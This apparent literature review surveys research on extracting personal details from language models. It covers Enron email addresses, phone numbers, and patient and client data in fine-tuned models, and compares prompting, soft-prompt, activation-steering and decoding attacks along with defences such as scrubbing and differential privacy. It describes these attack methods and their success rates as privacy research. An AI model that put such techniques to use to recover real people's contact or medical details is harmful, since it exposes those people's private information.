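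Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, call the two abilities memorization and association. They collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, leaving out Enron's own addresses because almost all of them consist of the first and last name, so a model could guess them. They queried each model once per person, with greedy decoding, and counted the first address in its output as its answer. The table gives the results for GPT-Neo 2.7B, the largest model they tested.

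| What the prompt contained | Correct addresses | Rate | Rate of a simple naming rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the training data | 285 | 8.80% | |
| The 50 tokens before the address | 177 | 5.47% | |
| "the email address of [name] is" | 1 | 0.03% | |
| The name inside an imitation of a quoted email's header | 40 | 1.24% | |
| The name and the address's domain | 381 | 11.77% | 15.75% |
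| The name and five known addresses at the same domain | 1,200 | 37.06% | 46.85% |

The model recovered almost no addresses when asked a plain question. A prompt imitating an email header worked better because it copied the lines that mail programs insert above a quoted message. Removing the header's first line left the request unchanged, but the model then recovered no addresses. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly continuing a familiar sequence and could hardly connect a name with an address.

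To check how many of the 40 correct answers could have been guesses, Huang and colleagues ran the same prompt on an equal number of Enron addresses that did not appear in the training corpus. The success rate fell to 0.19%, or about six addresses, so roughly 34 of the 40 depended on the training data.

The rates are much higher when the attacker knows the domain, but the model contributes little. The naming rule finds the most common of 28 patterns (such as first initial plus last name) in the example addresses and applies it to the new name. It outperformed GPT-Neo 2.7B in every comparison, so an attacker who knows where someone works would do better without the model. Of the model's 1,200 correct answers with five examples, only 17 followed none of the patterns.

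Huang and colleagues consider the risk to any particular person low, because an attacker who has the original context from a public corpus can read the address that follows it, and an attacker won't have the context if the corpus is private. This argument is sound when the attacker has a complete copy of the document, but weaker when the attacker has only part of it, such as the first half of a leaked email.

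Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Given only the name, the largest model recovered 3.31% of the email addresses (109 of 3,294) with the imitation header, and at most 0.81% of the phone numbers (25 of 3,101). For 40 of the 109 email addresses, the training data contained the prompt's exact header wording followed by the address. Shao and colleagues attribute the other 69 to the model associating the name with the address, but 69 is probably an upper limit, since some of those addresses may be guessable from the name.

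Shao and colleagues also compared contact details with ordinary facts, such as the country a town is in. They scored each pair of items by how often the two appeared near each other in the training data, giving closer appearances more weight. For example, each appearance within 10 characters added 1 to the score, and each one between 20 and 50 characters apart added 0.25. For pairs with a score of about 10, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J answered more than 30% of the factual questions correctly but less than 5% of the email questions. The researchers suggest that contact details are harder because they take several tokens, while most of the factual answers take one, and because phone numbers all look alike.

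### A soft prompt trained on known people

In *ProPILE*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023) designed a tool that lets people check whether a model reveals their personal details. Users supply their other details, which the tool puts into a prompt asking for the missing one. The team tested it on OPT-1.3B with 10,000 people whose name, phone number, email address and postal address appear together in The Pile. The model produced the right email address five times as often when the prompt included the person's phone number as well as their name. Adding another detail to the prompt more than doubled the rate of correct phone numbers.

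Kim and colleagues also compared the probability the model gave to a person's true detail with the probability it gave to the same kind of detail from a randomly chosen person. The true detail was more probable on average for every type they tested, though the difference for universities was not statistically significant. This shows that the model links a person's details, but not that it memorized them. A postal address suggests an area code and a name suggests an email address, so the true detail would probably score higher even for a person who was not in the training data.

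To test what a model's owner could extract with access to the weights, the team added a soft prompt of 20 vectors. They trained it on the phone numbers of 128 people from the training data and tested it on 10,000 others. The exact-match rate was 1.3%, or about 130 people, compared with 0.0047% for five handwritten prompts. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1.50%, also with 128 training people.) Training on only 16 people gave a rate of 0.12%.

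The size of the improvement is uncertain because the baseline of 0.0047% is odd, at less than one person in 10,000. In a separate test of the same model, one handwritten prompt found five correct numbers, which would be 0.05% if the test covered the same people. The soft prompt therefore multiplied the rate by between 26 and 280, depending on the baseline. The absolute gain is about 1.3 percentage points with either baseline.

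The vectors raised leakage only when they started as the embedding of the word "phone", not when they started at random or at the average of the whole vocabulary. They also could not be turned into an effective text prompt. When Kim and colleagues replaced each vector with the nearest real token, OPT-1.3B produced three correct numbers, down from five without the addition, and OPT-2.7B produced 15, up from 14. The average probability of the true number did rise, 57-fold for OPT-1.3B, but only to about 3.5 in a million.

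As with the challenge passages, overlap between the training and test groups could inflate the result. If some of the 10,000 people shared a company switchboard number with some of the 128, part of the 1.3% would come from the prompt. A test that allows only one person per employer would rule this out.

### Borrowing another person's context

In *PII-Compass*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) tried to substitute other training text for the original context. They assumed an attacker who has only the email text that precedes other people's phone numbers in the training data. The attacker puts up to 100 tokens of this text before a question about the target.

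The attack was tested on GPT-J, with the phone numbers of 1,952 people in the Enron emails as targets. None of six handwritten questions found more than 0.15% of the numbers, or three people. Placing a passage borrowed from one of 128 other people before the question raised this to 0.92%, or 18 people, for the best passage and question. Trying all 128 passages produced the right number at least once for 3.89% of the people. Using all six questions and three passage lengths, about 2,300 queries per person, raised this to 6.86%. Prompting with each number's true context found up to 6% with a single query.

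The gain did not come from asking more often. Nakka and colleagues had GPT-4 write 128 different questions, which together extracted 0.92% of the numbers. Sampling 128 answers to one handwritten question extracted at most 1.3%, and giving the model examples of other people's numbers extracted at most 0.36%.

Nakka and colleagues attribute the result to the model's internal representations of the prompts, in which the plain questions lay far from the real email contexts and the borrowed text moved them closer. Their later experiments suggest that the format of the surrounding text matters more than its meaning, as it did with Huang and colleagues' imitation header. Five tokens of punctuation from the end of an email header raised one prompt's success on email addresses from 3.9% to 6.8%, while a very similar five-token string gave only 5.5%.

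In the headline figure of "1 person in 15", a person counts as exposed if the right number appears anywhere among some 2,300 answers, and the attacker can't tell which answer that is. Some of the hits could also be lucky guesses. Colleagues in one office often have numbers that differ only in the last four digits, which leaves 10,000 possibilities, so a model that produced many different numbers in the right range would sometimes be correct by chance. Running the same queries for people who are absent from the training data would show how often this happens. The 0.92% figure is also optimistic, because the team picked the best passage after seeing the results.

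Later that year, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024), in *PII-Scope*, compared the main attacks on equal terms by using each to extract email addresses from GPT-J. Huang and colleagues' collection had only 404 email domains for 3,333 people, and the 30 most common domains covered almost 45% of the people. An attack that learns from a few known people would therefore learn the domains of many test subjects. Before the comparison, Nakka and colleagues kept only one person per domain and also dropped unclear names, which left 64 people for the attacker to learn from and 308 for the test.

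| Attack | What the attacker has besides the name | Best single query | At least one correct answer in many queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten question | nothing | 2.6% | 14.0% (256 queries) |
| Examples in the prompt | 64 people's names and addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% (440) |
| Soft prompt | the same 64 pairs, and the model's weights | 8.1% | 21.7% (164) |
| Borrowed context | real email text about the 64 people | 8.8% | 28.9% (768) |
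| True context | the text before the target's own address | 15.6% | 39.0% (256) |
| True context and soft prompt | both, for the target and the 64 people, and the weights | 22.7% | 31.2% (123) |

Nakka and colleagues report that repeated queries multiply the success rate by 1.4 to 5.4. The largest increases are partly due to the baseline, because the single-query figures for the handwritten question and the true context come from random sampling. With greedy decoding, the same attacks had success rates of 3.9% and 21.5% in one query, which reduces the gains to about 3.6-fold and 1.8-fold.

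The soft prompt brought no advantage over methods that need no access to the weights. Under greedy decoding, it raised the success rate from 3.9% with the best handwritten question to 8.1%, or about 13 more people out of 308. But typing a few known pairs into the prompt also reached 8.1%, and borrowed context reached 8.8%. When the attacker already had the target's true context, the soft prompt added about one percentage point. Differences this small could easily be due to chance with 308 people. The reported figures also favor the soft prompt, because the team gave the best result from 20 rounds of training without counting the effort of finding it.

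Training on so few people was also unstable, and results varied widely with the starting point of the vectors. The best run (8.44%) began from a string of unrelated words about light, a mat and moonlight. On average, random sentences were better starting points than a description of the task for three of the four question formats. Kim and colleagues had found the reverse for phone numbers, where only the task word worked. Nakka and colleagues could not explain their result, which may be noise because they used only 64 training examples.

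### When the prompt gives the answer away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most of the leakage in such studies is guesswork. They measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt:

overlap = (length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer) / (length of the answer).

Luo and colleagues ignore capital letters and punctuation when they measure the overlap between the prompt and the true answer. For an email address, they compute the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain (without ".com"), then average the two, weighted by length. Suppose the prompt is "The email of Jane Doe is" and the true address is jane.doe at Gmail. The prompt contains all seven letters of the first part and, because it includes the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail".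 The overlap is 11/12, or 0.92. They then count successes only among cases whose overlap is below a chosen threshold.

One study tested three multilingual models, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, on people from the models' public training data in 32 languages. Given a name, with or without one further detail, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, a success rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of which could be derived from the person's name. The model also produced 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian, and in each case the email address in the prompt contained the phone number's digits.

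Giving the model the 100 tokens before the detail in the training data changed the results little. The largest model recovered 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for recovered addresses and 0.50 for missed ones. For phone numbers, it was 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only a digit or two. The success rate was close to zero in every language when the overlap was below 0.5.

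Nearly all of the apparent leakage from these models is guessing. The strongest evidence comes from 16,826 people whose details were not in the training data. At every level of overlap, the model succeeded about as often for them as for people whose details it had trained on.

That conclusion is harder to extend to the Enron studies. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of control and found about six times as many correct answers for addresses in the training data. In *PII-Scope*, every test subject had a different domain, so a model that answered "Gmail" for everyone would have been right at most once. A person's name doesn't indicate their employer's domain, so most of the correct answers in that study must have involved some memory of the person or company. The difference probably arises because Enron addresses recur in signatures and quoted replies, while many addresses on ordinary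 web pages may appear only once or twice.

The overlap threshold can also exclude memorized addresses. Suppose Jane Doe's address is jane.doe at northwind, an invented employer. The prompt contains the first part but only two letters of the domain, and the overlap is 0.56. At a threshold of 0.5, Luo and colleagues would discard this case, even though the model could have produced the domain only by remembering it. Their low-overlap rate is therefore best treated as a lower limit on memorization. The comparison with unseen people doesn't have this problem.

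Luo and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-J and the Enron emails. Four question formats together produced 28 correct addresses, about half of them at general providers such as Hotmail. But the attack was weak, since Shao and colleagues had obtained 68 from the same model with one well-chosen format. Luo and colleagues say they did not consider attacks that use the weights, so they did not test ProPILE's soft prompt.

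Phone numbers would be the best test of it, because a name gives no clue to the digits. The same check would be useful for PII-Compass, where the borrowed text may contain a colleague's number that shares most of its digits with the target's.

### Real details and invented ones

A model asked for an email address nearly always writes one. With the imitation header, GPT-Neo 2.7B wrote an address for all 3,238 names that Huang and colleagues tested, and 40 were correct. Studies that ask for a named person's address can check the answer against the real one, but a study that collects everything a model outputs needs another way to separate real details from invented ones.

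*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) checked models' output against a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original Enron emails and the version in The Pile. An earlier study by other researchers had prompted GPT-Neo 1.3B 5,000 times with sentences such as a request to send an email to a support address, and reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers. Makhlouf and colleagues reran that experiment with the same prompts and somewhat different sampling.

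| GPT-Neo 1.3B, 5,000 prompts, average of three runs | Strings in the right format | Found in the Enron training data |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1,632 | 27 |
| Phone numbers | 939 | 15 |

Fewer than 2% of the strings were verified. The share that are real addresses is somewhat higher, because a real address from another part of The Pile would count as invented. Even a verified address may not be memorized, since a model that has learned Enron's naming pattern can assemble a real employee's address from a common first and last name. Makhlouf and colleagues count these assembled addresses as leaks because they still expose a real person's address.

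Larger models produced a higher share of real addresses. When the prompt was only an empty email header, 0.3% of the addresses from the 70-million-parameter Pythia were verified (1 of 379), compared with 4.1% for Pythia 1.4B (263 of 6,382) and 7.5% for GPT-J (374 of 4,963). The two larger models also invented far more addresses, because they wrote many more overall. On GPT-J, the empty header yielded 374 verified addresses per run, compared with 114 for the sentences about support addresses and 413 for the first words of real training emails.

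Repetition in the training data made the largest difference. Across all 63 runs, the models produced 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. They produced 1.4% of the phone numbers that occurred once and 26.3% of the most repeated ones. Huang and colleagues had seen the same tendency with names. The median address in their collection occurred 6 times, and the median address that the imitation header recovered occurred about 20 times. People whose details appear in a signature block that others keep quoting are at much greater risk than people who gave their number once.

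These experiments never name a target, so they give little evidence of how easily an attacker could find a particular person's contact details. Someone who wants a specific person's address probably won't find it among the 374 real addresses they collect.

### Steering the model's internal activations

An attacker with the weights can also leave the prompt alone and change the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes on while the model processes text. *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on private facts about named people:

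1. Ask the model a fixed question about each of many people, and have an evaluator label each response by whether it reveals the private fact.
2. Record the output of every attention head (one of the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens) while the model reads the question, before it writes anything.
3. For each head, train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from that output.
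4. Use what the probes have learned to shift the activations when the model answers, so that it is more likely to reveal the fact.

Like a shared soft prompt, the probes are trained on data from many people, so a correct answer about someone outside that data must come from the model or from a guess.

The models may well have guessed, because the private fact was the sexual orientation of public figures, which has only a few possible values. GPT-4o-mini chose the people from those whose orientation is publicly known. The target models' training data is secret, so nobody can check an answer against the text it came from. A phone number would be a much harder test, since steering may make a model more likely to answer but cannot give it a ten-digit number it never stored.

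## Contact details in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning makes a model's answers about private people easier to check, because a researcher who trains a finished model further on a small collection of records knows every phone number in the collection and how often it occurs. Companies also fine-tune models on private records. *Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email corpus used to train a model that suggests wording as people write. It also notes that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune ChatGPT on their own data and release the result to the public.

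### Phone numbers in the Enron emails

Al Sahili and colleagues mixed 2,000 Enron emails that contain a phone number with 14,500 other emails. Half of the 2,000 appeared once in the mixture, and the rest appeared two to five times. The team fine-tuned two small models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and let it continue by greedy decoding. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

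| Copies of the email | Emails tested | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 250 | 37.6% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 250 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 250 | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 250 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

Llama's small dip at four copies is within the range of chance for groups of 250.

Training made three passes through the data, so the model saw a single-copy email three times and a five-copy email 15 times. Extraction depends heavily on the number of passes. For *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, SAFR AI fine-tuned Llama-7B on 1,000 passages and tried to recover 50-token suffixes from 50-token prefixes, drawing 20 samples per prefix. They recovered about a seventh of the suffixes after two passes, half after three and nine tenths after four. A model fine-tuned for only one pass would probably leak much less than the table suggests.

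Al Sahili and colleagues do not report how the two models did before fine-tuning, and the pretraining data of both may have included the public Enron emails. This probably matters little. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, LLaDA-8B, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, recovered 0.3% of Enron phone numbers before fine-tuning and 28.9% after it, while its rate for email addresses rose from 1.4% to 40.5%. A more serious concern is that Enron employees' signatures recur, so a number in a single-copy email may also appear in some of the other 14,500 emails. This would make the first row of the table too high.

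An attacker who can see token probabilities could discard many of the wrong numbers without any outside check. The model's likelihood separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 90.6% for Llama and 91.3% for Qwen, compared with 82.6% on the challenge passages. More elaborate scores gave no consistent improvement.

### Repetition in different contexts

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect of repetition in Llama 3.2 1B trained on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports. The model learned to write the follow-up plan, and personal names appeared only in the input, which it was never trained to reproduce. The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in the page headers were among the most frequent,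 but the model learned them only when the team raised the learning rate about tenfold.

The difference probably comes from what the researchers repeated. Al Sahili and colleagues copied whole emails, so each copy trained the model to continue the same words with the same number. In the hospital reports, a name could recur in many different sentences, so the model would get less training on any one continuation.

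Extraction also depends on whether the model is trained to output the detail. Given the 50 tokens before a name in the hospital reports, Llama 3.2 1B completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one after. When the prompt also included the first letter of the name, it gave 25 correct answers before fine-tuning and 91 after, but these covered only 15 different names each time. A customer record used only as input seems to be at less risk from this kind of attack than one the model learns to write out.

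### Searching for a prompt without knowing the answer

The attacks on the Enron emails and the hospital reports start from real text in the fine-tuning data. *GEP* (Zhu and Tran, 2025) starts from a name alone and uses greedy coordinate gradient search, the token-swapping method behind MiniPrompt, to find a better question. Its target was a patient's illness rather than a phone number, but the attacker is in much the same position.

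The researchers built a medical chatbot by fine-tuning BioGPT, a 347-million-parameter model, on general instructions and then on about 100,000 medical consultations. They inserted a sentence of the form "The disease or symptom of [name] is [symptom]", with an invented name, into 1,000 of the consultations.

The attacker doesn't know the illness, so the search instead looks for a few tokens to place after the patient's name that make the model likely to write "disease or symptom", the phrase that always precedes the illness in the inserted sentences. The attacker hopes the model will then name the illness. Zhu and Tran justify this with an argument about conditional probability that does not quite work, since making the phrase more likely need not make the right illness more likely to follow it. The method is still sensible, because it prompts the model to write in the format of the inserted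 records and keeps the answer out of the prompt.

| Decoding rule | Fixed question | Searched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.10% | 6.43% |
| Beam search | 0% | 3.27% |
| Top-k sampling | 0.22% | 9.07% |

These figures exaggerate what the search adds. The fixed question gets one answer per patient, while the search runs for up to 140 rounds and stops as soon as the true illness appears anywhere in the model's output. A real attacker could not check for the true illness and would end up with as many as 140 answers, many of them naming different illnesses. Some of the 1,000 patients also had common complaints such as abdominal pain, which a medical chatbot will often mention by chance. Running the same search on names that never appeared in the data would show how many of the successes are due to chance.

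Zhu and Tran also tried a more realistic version, in which they rewrote the consultations in the third person so that no fixed phrase came before the illness. They assumed the attacker knew the illnesses of half the patients, trained one shared prompt on those patients, and tested it on the other 500, whose illnesses were not used in the search. The prompt found the illnesses of between 2.07% and 4.53% of these 500, or at most about 23 people. But it could have learned to elicit the most common symptoms, and Zhu and Tran observe that many patients shared a symptom and that successes clustered at the same positions in the output. They give no result for a fixed question in this version, so it is unknown how much the search helped.

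### Invented patients and clients

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested a setting closer to a commercial chatbot. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented people, and had a language model extend each one into a conversation. For example, the user might later ask for an email to their doctor, and the assistant's reply would include the user's name, date of birth and email address. Each person appeared in about 2.6 conversations on average. Because the people are invented, the model cannot have learned their details in pretraining, a possibility that weakens experiments on Enron data.

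The attacker can query the fine-tuned model and see token probabilities but does not have its weights or the original model. The attacker always knows the target's name and may also have the target's age and other background details, a summary of the medical or legal problem, or the original record with the personal details removed.

Furukawa and Oprea changed the decoding and left the prompt unoptimized. Beam search can drop a correct answer early if its first token looks unlikely, so their method, COVA, keeps several hundred partial answers alive. For cities and dates of birth, it then corrects for answers that are common anyway:

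score = log p(answer | prompt with the person's name) − log p(answer | prompt without it)

If the model gives Chicago a probability of 0.05 with or without the name, Chicago's score is 0. If Boise has a probability of 0.004 with the name and 0.0005 without it, its score is about 2.1, so Boise ranks first even though Chicago is more probable.

The table shows how often the attacker's 50 best guesses included the true detail, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the medical conversations.

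| What the attacker knows besides the name | Email address | City | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.9% | 15.7% | 0.2% |
| The general style of the training conversations | 21.1% | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| Age, gender and similar details | 21.1% | 20.9% | 1.5% |
| The person's own record, with details removed | 20.8% | 22.6% | 2.6% |

Some of the extracted details are guesses. Before fine-tuning, the same model, given only the name, already produced 7.9% of the email addresses and 11.1% of the cities. Furukawa and Oprea treat the increase after fine-tuning as a measure of what the model learned about individuals. Some of the increase may also come from learning what such addresses generally look like, since the fine-tuning data contained thousands of synthetic ones. Testing the attack on invented people left out of that data would separate the two effects.

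The second row is the most informative. The attacker wrote a generic consultation in the style of the training data, about a headache for instance, and for emails and cities this worked as well as having the target's own redacted record. So the format mattered more than facts about the person, as it did with the imitation email header in Huang and colleagues' tests on pretrained models.

Dates of birth were essentially safe. An attacker who knows someone's age could list 50 dates from the twelve months that match that age and include the correct one about 14% of the time, far more often than the model did.

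An attacker on a public corpus can download text about the target or put other people's known details into the prompt, but these options are missing here. Furukawa and Oprea tried the second with eight public name–email pairs from Enron, and the success rate for email addresses fell from 15.9% to 8.0%. Examples helped in *PII-Scope*, but they came from the same email collection as the targets. Examples from an unrelated source probably lead the model to produce the wrong format.

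Larger models leaked more. When the attack had a summary of the symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning raised its success rate at recovering email addresses by 4.8 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and 13.8 points at 14 billion, but not at 3 billion. The attack also worked on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash through its commercial interface, which returns probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. When given only a name, the attack found the correct email address within 50 guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

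### What carries over to pretraining data

Success rates on fine-tuned models do not carry over to people whose details appear only in pretraining data. *Leak It* (2026) provides a fairly close comparison, because its attack also starts from the text just before the detail. It tests 500 documents from The Pile and samples 32 continuations for each. A document counts as leaked only if the model produces the exact detail and does not also produce it after an unrelated prefix. Pythia 6.9B leaked 21.3% of the email addresses and 9.5% of the phone numbers. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, produced 44.8% of the phone numbers that appeared once in its fine-tuning data, in one attempt each. The rate is probably far lower for details that occur only once in pretraining data, since Makhlouf and colleagues' untargeted prompts produced almost no such email addresses.

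The reason is mostly the training schedule. Fine-tuning goes through a small collection several times and then stops, whereas pretraining typically includes a document once or a few times among hundreds of gigabytes of other text, much of which comes after it.

Several patterns seem to hold in both settings. Exact copies of a passage raise the risk of extraction, larger models leak more, and a prompt in the format of the training text works better than a plain question. Likelihood also helps identify correct answers, although the evidence for contact details comes only from fine-tuned models.

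Low recovery from a pretrained model may understate what it stores. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on name–email pairs from Enron and then on Wikipedia text, after which the models recalled fewer addresses. Without any genuine records, the attacker then asked the model for email addresses and fine-tuned it on its most confident answers. On one model, this raised recovery from 42% to 63% of 100 targets. The same update produced no gain on a matching model that had never been trained on the pairs, so the extra addresses depended on earlier exposure.

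This result may carry over to pretraining data, but the models were deliberately trained to memorize the pairs, which is much more intensive than seeing them once on a web page. Recovery also fell sharply when the answers were random strings unrelated to the name. Phone numbers are similarly arbitrary, so they would probably be harder to recover than email addresses.

### Defences

Removing personal details before fine-tuning is the most direct defence. Furukawa and Oprea ran their conversations through Microsoft Presidio, a program that finds such details and replaces them with placeholders. It caught every email address and 99% of phone numbers, but only 62% of locations. It also hid far too much, since only 13% of the items it marked as dates were dates and the rest included drug doses. Models trained on the cleaned text sometimes wrote placeholders in their replies. On tasks that legitimately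 needed a personal detail, only 64.3% of medical replies and 84.8% of legal replies were free of placeholders. Furukawa and Oprea did not repeat the attack on the cleaned models, so their test measures the defence's drawbacks better than its benefit.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the model and adds noise to the training updates. Szep and colleagues found that it cut the number of real names the model produced from the hospital reports by more than 60%, counting any name in the data, not just the correct one. But training was unstable, and results varied widely between runs. Two methods applied after fine-tuning were more reliable, especially when the attacker sampled many answers. One trains the model to prefer text with the names masked, and the other lowers the scores of the tokens it should forget. Combining differential privacy with the first method gave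 little extra protection.

Keum and colleagues tested differential privacy and deduplication against their own untargeted attack on personal details. Both defences greatly reduced leakage, but the attack still extracted 772 genuine items from a GPT-Neo model trained with differential privacy and 770 from one trained on deduplicated data.

Treatments applied after fine-tuning may also have to withstand further training by a customer or an attacker. Li and colleagues' attack recovered far less from a model that had gone through explicit unlearning. Neither Al Sahili and colleagues nor Zhu and Tran tested defences, though Zhu and Tran point out that a filter for improbable text could catch the gibberish prompts their search produces.

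## How much optimization adds to plain prompting

Nearly every attack on the extraction challenge's passages has a published result for GPT-Neo 1.3B with a 50-token prefix, so results for this model give the best estimate of how much an attacker gains by training a prompt. The figures come from four teams that used different test passages, so only rows from the same team can be compared fairly.

| Team | Soft prompt | Decoding and ranking | Exact extraction rate |
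|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdayi and colleagues | none | greedy | 45.0% |
| Ozdayi and colleagues | fixed | greedy | 54.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | none | greedy | 46.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | fixed | greedy | 53.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | generated for each prefix | greedy | 65.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | none | 100 samples, lowest perplexity | 51.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | fixed, ordinary loss | 100 samples, lowest perplexity | 60.8% |
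| Zhang and colleagues | fixed, smoothed loss | greedy | 58.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | fixed, smoothed loss | 100 samples, calibrated confidence | 62.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | fixed, combined losses | self-consistency | 65.2% |

In three pairs of rows, the same team used the same decoder, and the only difference was whether the attacker added a fixed soft prompt trained with the ordinary loss. The soft prompt added 9.3 points for Ozdayi and colleagues, 7.2 for Wang and colleagues and 9.5 for Zhang and colleagues. A fair estimate of the gain for this model is therefore seven to ten points, about half of the 20-point gap between the lowest and highest figures in the table.

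The two soft prompts that reach 54.3% and 58.7% with greedy decoding both have 100 vectors. Smoothing the loss probably explains about 1.5 points of the difference, going by Zhang and colleagues' own ablation. The rest may come from longer training, though nobody has tested this. Ozdayi and colleagues made at most about 1,640 updates to their prompt, using batches of 128 and 15 passes through 14,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues made up to about 7,900 updates, using batches of 32 and up to 20 passes through 12,600 pairs, and their learning rate was twice as high.

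### Decoding, tuning and ranking

The 17.8 points between plain greedy decoding (45.0%) and the full Ethicist attack (62.8%) can be split into four steps:

- Sampling 100 suffixes and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity adds 6.3 points.
- Training a soft prompt with the ordinary loss adds 9.5.
- Smoothing the loss adds 1.5.
- Ranking by calibrated confidence adds 0.5.

The 6.3-point figure is the least certain because it comes from comparing two papers that used different test passages. Zhang and colleagues found similar gains with a trained prompt, where replacing greedy decoding with 100 samples added 4.1 points and beam search added 5.8. So better decoding adds roughly four to six points with or without a soft prompt.

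Ranking matters much more for the score at 100 errors. Ethicist raised that score from 322 to 538. Calibrated confidence accounts for 58 to 63 of the 216 additional answers, depending on whether it is added before or after the soft prompt.

Searching for better sampling settings yields little further gain. Yu and colleagues used a program to search five settings for up to 1,000 rounds and reached 49.4%, compared with 48.8% with settings picked by hand.

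### One answer or a hundred

How much a soft prompt helps also depends on how many answers the attacker can check. Al-Kaswan and colleagues drew 100 candidates per prefix without a soft prompt, and these included the true suffix for 66.9% of prefixes. Ethicist's 100 candidates, drawn with a soft prompt, included it for 69%, a difference that could easily be chance.

An attacker who can test every candidate, for example by dialling a phone number, would therefore gain almost nothing from the soft prompt. An attacker who must settle on one answer gains about 13 percentage points, from 49.8% to 62.8%. This is because tuning seems mostly to turn suffixes the model could already produce into its usual output. In Zhang and colleagues' counts, Ethicist's answer had come up in an average of 85 of the 100 draws when it was correct and 30 when it was wrong.

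These figures may understate how many new suffixes can be extracted with tuning. Ethicist's sampler discards unlikely tokens more aggressively, so it might have found well under 67% without the soft prompt.

### More of the original text

A longer prefix improves extraction more than any change in how the prompt is trained. Yang and colleagues ran three fixed-prompt attacks on GPT-Neo 1.3B with 100 prompt vectors and prefixes of three lengths.

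| Prefix length (tokens) | Ozdayi and colleagues' prompt | Ethicist | CoSPED | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.6% | 61.2% | 64.5% | 10.9 |
| 100 | 76.2% | 79.3% | 80.8% | 4.6 |
| 150 | 92.5% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 2.6 |

Giving the oldest attack 50 more tokens of true text raised its score by 22.6 points, about twice the gain from CoSPED's new losses and decoding at the shorter length. At 150 tokens, all the attacks scored nearly the same.

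The table has no row for plain prompting, so it doesn't show how much the soft prompts still add with prefixes of 100 or 150 tokens. Ozdayi and colleagues found that their prompt's advantage over plain prompting shrank as the prefix grew, and they concluded that the attack mainly benefits an attacker who knows little of the original text. Zhang and colleagues tested plain sampling only with prefixes of 10 to 50 tokens, and the extraction rate grew about linearly over that range.

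The way the challenge's organisers chose the passages suggests that CoSPED may do worse than plain prompting at 150 tokens. They kept only passages that GPT-Neo completes from some prefix, and their loading script supplies exactly 150 tokens of context for each. If they tested at that length, plain greedy decoding would complete almost every suffix, and CoSPED's 95.1% would be slightly worse than using no soft prompt. The Delft account gives the length as 100 tokens, but that is very unlikely, because the soft prompts would then have lowered the model's score by about 20 points at 100 tokens.

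Ordinary training text shows a similar pattern. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 random passages from the web-page portion of The Pile and measured the probability that three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the true 32-token suffix. They placed nothing, a related document or an unrelated document before the prefix. Longer prefixes made the true suffix more probable in all three models and reduced the effect of the added document. With short prefixes, the document pushed some suffixes below the team's threshold and raised a smaller number above it, nearly all of which were already close to the threshold.

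These documents were not optimized for extraction, and the probability threshold was low, about one in nine million. Still, the result supports Ozdayi and colleagues' finding that whatever an attacker places before the prefix has the most influence when the prefix is short.

### Larger models

The next table shows how many points three methods add to plain prompting on models of different sizes. The sampling figures come from Al Sahili and colleagues, who drew 20 suffixes per prefix and kept the most likely one. The other figures come from Wang and colleagues, so comparisons with the sampling column are rougher.

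| Model | Plain prompting | Gain from 20 samples (points) | Gain from a fixed soft prompt (points) | Gain from a generated soft prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 18.9% | 0.9 | 5.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 46.0% | 4.8 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 54.0% | 4.7 | 10.1 | 16.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 23.6% | 6.2 | 8.2 | 27.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 41.6% | 7.3 | 8.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.7% | 4.3 | 6.8 | 15.2 |
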